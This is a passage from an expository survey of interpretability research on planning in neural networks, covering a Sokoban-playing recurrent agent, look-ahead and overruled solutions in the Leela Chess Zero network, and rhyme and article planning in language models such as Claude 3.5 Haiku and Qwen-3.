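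The answers decoded over the whole board form arrows that usually join into routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues decoded them at every tick and watched the routes form. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target until the two met, and several grew at once. In one level, the early plan sent two boxes to the same target. One of those boxes could reach no other target, and by the fifth tick the plan sent the other box elsewhere. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route during play, the plan changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of their five examples.

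The levels in these examples were designed by hand to make the plans easy to see, so we can't infer from them how often the network revises a plan. But across 1,000 ordinary episodes, the decoded plans predicted the agent's later moves more accurately as it spent more ticks thinking.

To test whether the network uses these plans, the researchers made 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at each square on the short route, and the direction that leads along the long route at its start. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level the long way, and how often it did so after the same edits with randomly initialised probes.

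| Edited plan | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | Trained | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | Trained | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Most of the results for random probes varied widely from probe to probe, so some random edits evidently also steered the agent away from the short path. The clearest result is for box routes in the third layer, where trained probes succeeded about twenty times as often as random ones. Each set of 200 levels consists of only 25 designs, rotated and mirrored.

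Taufeeque and colleagues (the 2024 group) ran a harder test on about 24,000 positions from the most difficult standard levels. Editing the planned direction of a box changed its movement as intended 49.3% of the time. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping the box. Editing the agent's own planned direction worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% by the looser measure. The plan for the boxes therefore seems to control play on difficult levels, while the evidence for the agent's planned path comes mostly from levels built to test it.

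Bush and colleagues fitted new probes to versions of the network from the first 50 million steps of training, and counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels each version could solve when given five thinking steps. Versions whose plans were easier to decode gained more from the extra steps. On its own this is modest evidence, since many abilities improve together early in training. However, the gain also correlated with how much the decoded plan improved during the thinking steps, as we would expect if the network used them to plan.

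### How the network extends and abandons paths

These findings do not establish how the network chooses between plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search by generating several plans and selecting the one with the highest predicted value. They could not find a stored value for each plan. The thinking time a level needed also did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

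Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, reached a different view by studying the weights of the same network. It has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. They classed 59 of these as path channels, in which strong activation marks squares where the agent or a box will move in a particular direction, and neighbouring marks make up a path. In a box-right channel, for example, strong activation marks the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

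Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover those up to about fifty steps away. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times. If the first box must go right and the second down, the second push stays in a long-term channel until the agent has made the first.

To check that these channels hold the plan, the researchers erased the information the channels had carried over from earlier steps, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did this to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels. Editing the box channels directly changed the agent's next action as intended 86.3% of the time, compared with 53.2% for the agent channels. The researchers say the second figure is lower because the agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, which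 may also help explain the weak result for the agent's path in 2024.

A path begins when kernels that read the board activate squares near the agent, a box or a target. A second type of kernel extends the path by copying the activation to the next square in the same direction, and a third turns it by passing the activation to a channel for a different direction. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path usually turns only when it cannot continue straight. Walls and targets stop a path by adding negative activation.

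These kernels contain part of a transition model, the component of a planner that specifies the result of each action. For instance, they encode that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right and can be pushed right again from there. The model is only partial because the network works on each box separately and never represents a complete future board.

When two paths leave the same square, the channels for their directions suppress each other and only the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, the network soon settled on one of them. After the researchers set the kernels between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

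The strength of a path also determines when the network abandons it. In one large level, a path growing back from the target went straight at a fork because the straight kernels are stronger. It then turned at a wall and ran into a second one. The negative activation at the second wall spread back along the path and weakened it as far as the fork, where the other branch took over and eventually met the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activation at the second wall to be positive, the network drew its path straight through the wall instead of backtracking.

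They repeated this intervention at moments in 512 levels when a path had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activation. It prevented the weakening 85.1% of the time in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the other uses of negative activation in short-term channels, such as suppressing rival directions. The results support their account of backtracking more strongly for distant moves than for the next few.

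This mechanism is close to search as computer scientists usually define it, because the network holds competing partial paths and drops those that fail. It also suggests that the DRC does more than recognise common dead ends, since a rule that recognised a dead end in advance would not need to plan a path into it and then drop that path.

### What remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the channels, and some of these seem to matter on more difficult levels. Their account doesn't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape sometimes changes which plan the network chooses, for reasons unrelated to the best solution. Paths tend to grow toward boxes and targets, but only when these are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other.

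They reverse-engineered a single network. They are fairly confident that other DRCs of the same size trained on Sokoban work the same way, but a different architecture might learn something else. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a non-recurrent network that plays Sokoban, and preliminary probing results from a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

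### Levels the network fails

Bush and colleagues built levels in which the agent can block a corridor by pushing a box onto the nearest target. The box stands beside this target at the corridor's mouth, and another box and target lie at the far end. The agent has to push the first box out of the way and leave the nearby target empty until later. In their examples with a corridor 14 squares long, the plans decoded early on were to push the first box straight onto the nearby target. Without thinking steps, the agent followed these wrong plans and failed.

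With five thinking steps, the decoded path grew backward from the far end of the corridor. Once it reached the corridor's entrance, the plan for the nearby box changed and the agent solved the level. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed more thinking steps for longer corridors, from none for 2 squares to two for 10 squares and three for 14.

In a similar set of 200 levels, the agent solved none without thinking steps and the vast majority with them. The researchers could also get the agent to solve some of these levels without more time by editing the network's activations to represent either the agent stepping into the corridor's entrance or the box moving aside. The effect depended on the layer they edited, but it confirms that the missing piece of the plan caused at least some of the failures.

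Mistaken pursuit explains these results best. If the agent's goal were to fill the nearest target as soon as possible, it would have no reason to push the box away from that target when given more time to think. The network's weights were the same in both conditions, and only the time available differed. It is harder to rule out that the agent has a habit of pushing a nearby box onto a nearby target, which the longer plan overrides if that plan is ready in time.

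The network fails on very large levels for another reason. The 2024 group replaced its output stage, which fits only 10×10 boards, with a small probe that let it play on boards of any size. It then solved long zigzag levels up to 15×15 but failed from 16×16 upward, however long it was given to think. Taufeeque and colleagues traced failures of this kind to activation that fades as a path gets longer. On a 40×40 board, the plan faded out after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the network's memory by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25×25 and the 40×40 level. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40×40 level got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere changed at random.

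This failure has features of both malfunction and mistaken pursuit, because part of the planning mechanism fails while the network is still working toward the intended result. The network probably wasn't pursuing an unintended goal, because the repair strengthened paths in general without adding information about where the boxes should go, and the network then finished the levels correctly.

We know less about the 23% of medium levels that the network fails in ordinary play. It solves some of them when given thinking steps, and the premature first push in those levels resembles the corridor mistake. To learn why it fails the rest, researchers could decode the plan just before the push that made each level unsolvable. If the plan contained that push, the plan was wrong. Otherwise, either the agent departed from its plan or the probe misread it. Misreadings would be common enough to matter,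 since the 2024 probe for box directions had an F1 score of 0.86 on hard levels.

The network can depart from a plan that researchers have written into it. In the 2024 experiments, it usually returned to a better plan once they stopped editing, and it often resisted edits that would trap a box. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that it may have resisted because the edits changed only one square and left contradictory information on the others.

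### Whether the network has a goal that could be changed

Bush and colleagues gave the network boards with boxes and targets but no agent. The network still formed routes between them, although in some cases the plan later disappeared. They infer that it searches for plans that achieve the goal of connecting boxes to targets. The experiment shows that the planning process generalises well beyond training. But boxes can't move without an agent, so the result fits equally well with a routine that draws routes whenever boxes and targets are present, whether or not the routes are usable.

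Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the DRC a mesa-optimiser. They point to its planning process and to the strength of its paths, which they regard as a learned value function (a measure of how good each option is). This value differs from the training reward, which penalises every step, because path strength does not reflect a path's length. In one test, they started the network with a 13-square path and a 7-square path, each drawn to within two squares of the target, and it kept the longer one. When the longer path had three squares left to draw and the shorter one had two, it kept the shorter. The network keeps whichever path connects first, which is usually the shorter one because paths grow one square at a time.

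The evidence for the optimisation process is strong, but the evidence for a separate objective is weaker. Path strength determines which route the network keeps. Routes lead to targets because certain kernels start paths at targets and stop them there, and these kernels are also part of the planning mechanism. Taufeeque and colleagues hope that future work will make it possible to find and correct a model's goals.

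In the 2024 experiments, Taufeeque and colleagues came closest to changing a destination. They trained a probe to predict which target the agent would fill next and used it to edit the activations. The agent's action changed to match the edit only 4.6% of the time, or 13.2% by the more lenient count. Even a successful edit would have changed only the order in which the agent filled the targets.

Eight channels mostly represent where the targets and other objects are, and they are a more promising place to intervene. If researchers wrote a false target into these channels and the agent pushed a box there, the edit would have changed the plan's destination. The network would then misrepresent where the targets are, but its goal would still be to get boxes onto targets. To change the goal, researchers would have to alter the kernels so that paths extended backward from something else, such as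 empty corners, while the rest of the planning process worked as before.

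## Look-ahead in a chess network, and cases where it is overruled

Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines, contains a network that chooses a move in a single pass through its layers, whereas the Sokoban network works on its plan over several passes per move. The full engine combines this network with Monte Carlo tree search, a separate program that tries out lines of play and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. To study the network alone, researchers switch off the search, so any look-ahead they find must happen within that single pass.

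The network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with the 64 squares of the board in place of tokens. Each square has a list of 768 numbers, which 15 layers update in turn. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. For every board position, each head computes a 64×64 table of weights that set how much each square draws on each of the others. After the last layer, a "policy head" gives every legal move a probability, based on the numbers at the piece's starting square and at its target, the square where it lands. A "value head" estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

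A slightly smaller network of the same kind, playing this way without any search, has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, far higher than most amateurs reach. As in Sokoban, such play could also come from learned rules about the current position, for example that a knight attacking two pieces at once is usually well placed.

### Future moves inside the network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for positions that such rules would not solve. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line for both players. They discarded puzzles that a much smaller network found easy and kept those that Leela solved and in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with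 a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the checkmate is the third move.

For each puzzle, the researchers altered the board by a single piece or pawn, so that Leela gave the winning move a much lower probability but the small network's output hardly changed. They then patched activations from the altered board into the run on the original board, one square at a time, and measured the effect on the log odds of the winning move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its probability.

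In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. In the example, that square is h4, which the rook won't reach until two moves later. Apart from the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

In later layers, the target of the first move becomes the most important square instead. Head L12H12, in layer 12, helps transfer the information. One of its 4,096 weights sets how much the first move's target draws on the third move's target. When Jenner and colleagues set only this weight to zero, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.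 Information about the third move therefore reaches the square that determines the first move, as look-ahead requires.

Other heads seem to compute what a piece could do after it has moved. In 78 of the network's 360 heads, the weights resemble the legal moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. In puzzles with longer lines, Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece that would land on the third move's target square and blocked them from carrying information out of that square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, whereas blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

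Finally, they trained a probe that takes the target of the first move and predicts the target of the third. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a randomly initialised network.

These results are strong evidence of look-ahead, but they come from a special set of positions. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection. The effects were generally weaker in the other selected puzzles, where the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the rest of the head. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they don't claim that the network searches by comparing several lines.

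### Longer and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer lines and found information about the fifth move and the seventh, which is the player's own fourth. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves. Their accuracy for the seventh move was low, though above that of probes on a random network.

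How the network handles a line depends heavily on the type of position. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. The head L12H12 was most important when the first two moves land on one square and the third lands on another, especially if the line ends in checkmate. Another head, L12H17, was more active in longer lines without a checkmate. When all three moves land on different squares, patching any single head had little effect.

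Cruz also tested 609 puzzles in which Leela was about equally likely to choose either of two first moves. Patching the third-move square of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line's first move. We would expect this if the network compares continuations, because spoiling the end of one line should make the other more attractive. But the result shows only that the two lines compete. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, Taufeeque and colleagues traced how one path suppresses another and how the network abandons a path that fails.

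Cruz concedes that these experiments can't settle whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. L12H12 seems to respond to the same arrangement of target squares whether it occurs in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. That suggests a general mechanism rather than a separate rule for each distance, but it is closely tied to one kind of exchange. In either case, information about later moves affects the first move.

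### Forgotten puzzles

In all of these puzzles, Leela either got the answer right or favoured two good moves about equally. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied puzzles that it gets wrong. They used the logit lens, which shows what a network would output if it stopped after a given layer. They set the later layers' contributions to zero and passed the result through the policy head, which gave a full set of move probabilities for every layer.

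A tournament between the layers tested whether these intermediate outputs were meaningful. The rating rose from 609 after layer 0, the first layer, to 1,117 after layer 11 and 1,670 after layer 13, the second-to-last. The complete network reached 2,268. The intermediate layers therefore play real but weaker chess, and the final layer adds about 600 points.

In some puzzles, however, an intermediate layer ranks the correct move first but the complete network does not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. In one, the player can force checkmate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen, and every other move loses. The table shows the probability of the winning capture and of the complete network's two highest-rated moves, both queen retreats.

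| After layer | Queen takes f1 | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 66.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 59.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Final | 5.8% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

Using selection criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They counted a puzzle as forgotten only if the network missed the correct first move but, once that move was played for it, gave each of the player's remaining moves a probability above 50%. They also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of various sizes.

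The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate. Most of the correct moves are checks or captures, but in 68.3% of cases the network played a quiet move instead.

### Whether the network had looked ahead

An intermediate layer could rank the correct move first by luck. The queen capture in the table already ranked first after layer 0, probably because the early layers favour captures in general. Since 77.9% of the correct moves in forgotten puzzles are captures, an early layer would often pick the right move for reasons unrelated to the moves that follow.

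Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching showed the same shift in importance from the target square of the third move to that of the first. Probes decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so at least part of this gap may come from the positions. As before, setting the crucial weight in L12H12 to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In the queen example, it reduced the final probability of the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%.

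But these experiments show only that look-ahead supports a move the network doesn't play. To claim that the network found the solution and then rejected it, we also need to know that look-ahead had made that move the network's top choice.

Sandmann and colleagues tested this too. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move more than 95% of the patches to random squares did. Look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for the test. In 2,068 of the puzzles with look-ahead, the correct move was still the first choice after layer 13. Cutting the weight in L12H12 removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these 2,068 puzzles. Cutting the corresponding weight in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. When the strongest other weight in each of the two heads was cut instead,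 the figure was only 7.5%.

Look-ahead was demonstrably necessary in several hundred of the 8,648 puzzles. The true number is probably higher, because the information can also travel by other routes. Several hundred are enough to establish that the network sometimes finds a solution by looking ahead and then plays something else.

The value head also favours the solution. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. The researchers obtained these estimates by playing each move on the board and running the network again on the new position. On average, the value head put the chance of a win at only 21.6% in the original position and at 75.6% after the solution. The 97.0% therefore shows that the network detects the win one move later, not that it detected a win in the original position and chose a different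 move anyway.

The low estimate in the original position is consistent with the network's play. The network is unlikely to play the winning move, so if we weight the value head's estimate after each legal move by the probability that the network plays that move, the average chance of winning is 23.0%.

### What overrules the solution

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move is still the first choice after the last layer's attention step, but the next step, which processes each square separately, ranks another move above it. Because the network so often replaces a sacrifice with a quiet move, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned a preference for safe play.

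To measure such preferences, they used formulas from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose developers wrote its evaluation rules by hand. The formulas score concepts such as the safety of a king or the threats a player faces. For each layer, the researchers calculated how much its choice of moves would change a score on average:

preference = sum over legal moves of (probability of the move × change in the score)

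Suppose a layer gives a probability of 0.7 to a quiet move that raises the safety of the player's own king by 20 points and 0.3 to a sacrifice that lowers it by 30. The layer's preference for king safety is then 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5 points. In 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers shifted toward moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

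They then used ordinary positions to calculate the direction in the activations that most increases the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and steered the network against this preference by subtracting that direction on all 64 squares after layer 13. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. At the strength that worked best, the network solved 519 puzzles it had failed before steering and failed 129 it had solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that were not used to choose it. Random directions helped far less.

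This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but it is less specific than the 71.7% figure makes it seem. The winning move in a puzzle is often an attack, so a push toward aggressive play would raise the score even if caution had not caused the original mistakes. In the general set, the steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. The higher rate on forgotten puzzles suggests that steering helps to restore existing solutions, but it must also do something else, because the other puzzles had no earlier solution to restore.

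Alternatively, steering may just make checks and captures more likely, whatever their risk. Sandmann and colleagues measured how closely 31 of Stockfish's concepts track such moves. Concepts that track them more closely tended to recover more forgotten puzzles (a correlation of 0.45), but three of the four safety concepts recovered clearly more than this relationship predicts. They also steered in layer 2, long before the solution is lost. In the forgotten puzzles that this recovered, about three quarters of the correct move's gain in log odds arose in the final layer. The early steering had mostly weakened the final layer's tendency to overrule the intermediate outputs, while hardly changing those outputs themselves.

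Leela's developers trained the policy head to match how often the search examines each move in games the engine plays against itself. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the move it examined most was the correct one in 99.4% of them, so the training objective does not explain the network's errors. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. Most likely they never did, and the network applied a preference that works well in ordinary games to positions where it is wrong.

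If the final layer were removed and the engine took its move directly from layer 13, it would find the correct first move in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles but miss it in 23.3% of the solved ones. Turning the external search back on is a much better fix. With the complete network, the engine finds the correct first move in 92.0% of forgotten puzzles when it can search 128 positions, and in 99.1% when it can search 2,048.

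### Explaining the wrong move

In at least some of the puzzles where the network missed a sacrifice, its look-ahead had already found the right move, but a learned preference determined what it played. Someone who saw only the queen's retreat would probably conclude that the network had not looked far enough ahead to find a checkmate in two, and watching it miss thousands of similar sacrifices would strengthen that impression. They would naturally try to fix the problem by improving its look-ahead.

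In these puzzles the plan was correct but didn't determine the move. The mistakes in the blocked Sokoban corridors look just as short-sighted, but they came from a wrong plan. The two failures need different fixes, and recording more wrong moves would not show which fix is needed.

It is harder to say which of the three explanations the forgotten puzzles support. If the preference for safety is a habit that operates regardless of what the look-ahead finds, the failure is a malfunction. If it is a rule of thumb that the network uses to win games, overruling the solution is a mistaken pursuit of the intended goal. Alternatively, the network might value safety for its own sake, which would be an unintended goal.

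The other-goal explanation has the least support. The network plays sacrifices, which occur in 26% of the puzzles it solves in the general set, and the final layer that often overrules the solution also makes it a much stronger player. The concept scores measure only what a single move changes, so they can't show whether the network would carry out a longer manoeuvre to make its king safer even if that meant giving up a win, as we might expect if safety were its goal.

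To tell whether the preference is a habit or a rule of thumb, we would need to know how the network stores it and combines it with the result of looking ahead. Sandmann and colleagues did not find this mechanism. They also acknowledge that Stockfish's concepts are human-made stand-ins for whatever the network represents, and that they ran the causal experiments on only one network. So although forgotten puzzles occur in other Leela networks, we don't know whether those networks overrule solutions in the same way.

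The puzzles are also evidence against predicting behaviour from a detected plan alone, which matters for any argument from planning to goals. A researcher who looked only at the future moves represented in the middle layers would have predicted the queen capture, but the network would have retreated its queen.

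## Planning ahead in language models

Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next token in existing text. Given the beginning of a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable, then repeats this for the token after it. A poor prediction doesn't change the text that follows, whereas a careless move in chess or Sokoban can spoil the game many moves later.

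In teacher forcing, the model always continues from the original text, so it never has to carry on from its own mistakes. Hanna and Ameisen cite an argument by Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) that this may weaken the pressure to plan. If the text reads "an accountant", a model that hasn't anticipated "accountant" may predict "a". It gets only that token wrong, then receives the correct "an" and can predict the profession from there.

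Next-token training can also favour planning, because the person who wrote the text usually knew what they would write next. A model can predict "an" reliably only by anticipating the word after it, and the middle of a line of verse may depend on the rhyme the poet had in mind. Training also shapes early computations to help later ones. Each token can draw on the activations at earlier tokens, so training on an error in predicting "accountant" changes how the model processes the words before it.

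Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only in cases where planning prevents enough errors to justify the capacity it uses. A model might plan for a common point of grammar but not for a rhyme.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

The clearest example of a longer plan comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

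The feature circuit for "rabbit" led back to the line break, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, choosing a word that suited both the rhyme and the meaning only when it reached the end of the second line.

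Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the "rabbit" feature affected the line by changing features at the line break and having the model write the line again. The feature's activity alone would be weak evidence of planning, since a line about a carrot might activate it by association. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line suited to "habit" instead. They also suppressed both words and injected a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. This made "green" a likely ending when they did it at the line break, but had no effect at other tokens.

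The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it (backward planning). In the circuit for "like", the "rabbit" features strengthened features for comparisons, which make phrases such as "like a" more likely.

To test whether the result held more widely, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, it normally wrote about the peaceful night. With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", it described the path of a lone white rabbit. Neither ending rhymes with "light", so the injected word had overridden the rhyme.

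Some injected words fit their lines better than others. In a verse about a bot named Claude, injecting "green" produced a line in which the bot tried to be "helpful and green". One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal at least as much as the word.

These experiments show that Haiku can plan a line of verse, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the model did not plan or the auxiliary network lacked features for the planned words. They also warn that the cases they present are selected successes, and that their circuits gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

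### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in Qwen-3, Alibaba's family of open models. They studied five sizes, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights (0.6B to 14B). Their simplest task used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model had to continue each one with "a" or "an", and 105 of them called for "an".

When "a" was correct, all five models chose it more than 80% of the time. The two smallest always wrote "a", the 4B and 8B models got some of the "an" cases right, and the 14B model got more than 80% of them right. In another task, the models had to choose between "is" and "are" after sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The models from 8B upward always wrote "is" when one animal remained, while the 4B model scored slightly below chance.

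The smaller models could do the subtraction but could not use the answer one word earlier, when choosing the verb. They wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb.

Even some models that did poorly had the relevant features. The 4B and 8B models often had active features for words like "accountant" before they chose the article, but far fewer when they wrongly wrote "a" than when they correctly wrote "an". The two smallest models rarely had any. The 14B model had many whether it succeeded or failed.

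To test whether these features mattered, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero in examples the models got right and multiplied them by five in examples they got wrong. Zeroing them made "an" less likely where it was correct, and boosting them made it much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Boosting random features did not help. Neither intervention had much effect on examples that called for "a". Because "a" is much more common, a model can write "a therapist" by default, but that default has to be overridden for it to write "an accountant".

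The planning features raise the probability of "an" mostly through other features, such as those that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features but froze all the others, the effect largely disappeared, and the intervention did harm as often as it helped.

The ability did not extend evenly to other languages. In Spanish, none of the models correctly chose "la" more than 60% of the time, and they had few features for the planned nouns. Those features often represented the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Results were better in Chinese, where nouns take measure words, which work like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In ten test sentences, replacing the features of one planned noun with those of another produced the expected measure word in about 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the strongest.

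### Couplets in Qwen-3

To test for longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets. The 14B model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

The circuits in the larger Qwen-3 models showed much less preparation than those in Haiku, with little sign of a plan for most of the second line. Toward the end, features that detect an approaching line ending made the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match. Boosting these features early in the line made the rhyme appear more than two tokens too soon. Sometimes the model produced several rhyming words in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

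The researchers then weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models switched to a perfect rhyme with the new sound about 40% of the time. Since they rhymed perfectly only about 60% of the time without steering, this is good evidence of planning.

Steering also changed the words before the rhyme, and in the 8B and 14B models it changed them sooner than random variation did. To test whether the new words led up to the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original and steered lines and had the model finish them while steering it toward the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often after either line, so the new words did not lead to it any better than the old ones did. Without further steering, the model finished the steered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60%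 of the time.

The models showed some signs of shorter plans. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active while the model was still writing "in the". Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features in the openings of children's stories. After this, one story about a girl who saw a cat continued with "in the night", and others included phrases such as "recurring dream". But even in the 14B model, at most 10% of the outputs were coherent, contained the chosen word and adapted the preceding words to it.

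### Why Haiku and Qwen-3 differ

Planning a whole line may require a larger model. In the Qwen-3 family, larger models did better on almost every test. Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, and it replied, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No group of features met their criteria for planning, so a good rhyme doesn't show that a model planned it. Features for the sound and the compulsion in "had to grab" combined to produce "habit", and the features that promote the word mattered only at the last step.

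However, size can't be the whole explanation. Ma and Rui compared three families of open models, including Meta's Llama-3, by replacing activations with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The table shows how often each model switched to the new rhyme when they replaced the activations in every layer, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break.

| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
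|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B uses information stored at the line break, as Haiku does. Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many weights but continues to rely on the rhyme word itself. Within each family, larger models encoded the coming rhyme more clearly at the line break, even when they did not use that information. According to Ma and Rui, Maar and colleagues also found that most open models with up to 30 billion weights rely on the rhyme word.

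Ma and Rui found that in Gemma-3-27B, replacing activations at the rhyme word stops changing the rhyme around layer 30, while replacing them at the line break starts to change it. The effect at the line break is largest in layer 33, where a single replacement changes the rhyme 63% of the time. Five attention heads account for most of this effect. Changing only what these heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break switched the rhyme 57% of the time, while doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect.

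The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of couplets, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. But steering tests with ten rhyme sounds and many more prompts showed the same shift to the line break, with success rates of 85% to 95%. Gemma may store only the rhyme sound there, since Ma and Rui counted any word with the new rhyme as a success. In Haiku, the features represented particular words.

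Different methods probably explain some of the contrast between Haiku and Qwen-3. Lindsey and colleagues injected particular words, while Hanna and Ameisen steered the couplets toward sounds. A model has to prepare a line to end in "rabbit", but it needs very little preparation to end one in some word that rhymes with "stayed". Lindsey and colleagues also demonstrated backward planning with example lines and a close study of one couplet, rather than with the numerical test that Qwen-3 failed. If someone ran that test on Haiku, its advantage might be smaller than the examples suggest.

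However, differences in method can't explain everything. Hanna and Ameisen's procedure missed many rhyme features, but Ma and Rui replaced complete activations, which include whatever the features miss, and still found no effect at the line break in any Qwen3 model. When Hanna and Ameisen did steer Qwen3 toward particular words, the text before those words seldom adapted. Haiku probably plans further ahead than these models, but we can't tell whether its size or its training is responsible, because Anthropic has not published its size and its training differs too.

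### The role of training

The evidence on whether instruction tuning improves planning is mixed. Hanna and Ameisen compared the instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models with their base versions, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The base models did slightly better on "a" and "an", but only the instruction-tuned models learned to choose "is" reliably. Since instruction tuning emphasises mathematics, the difference may come from the training material rather than from a general gain in planning.

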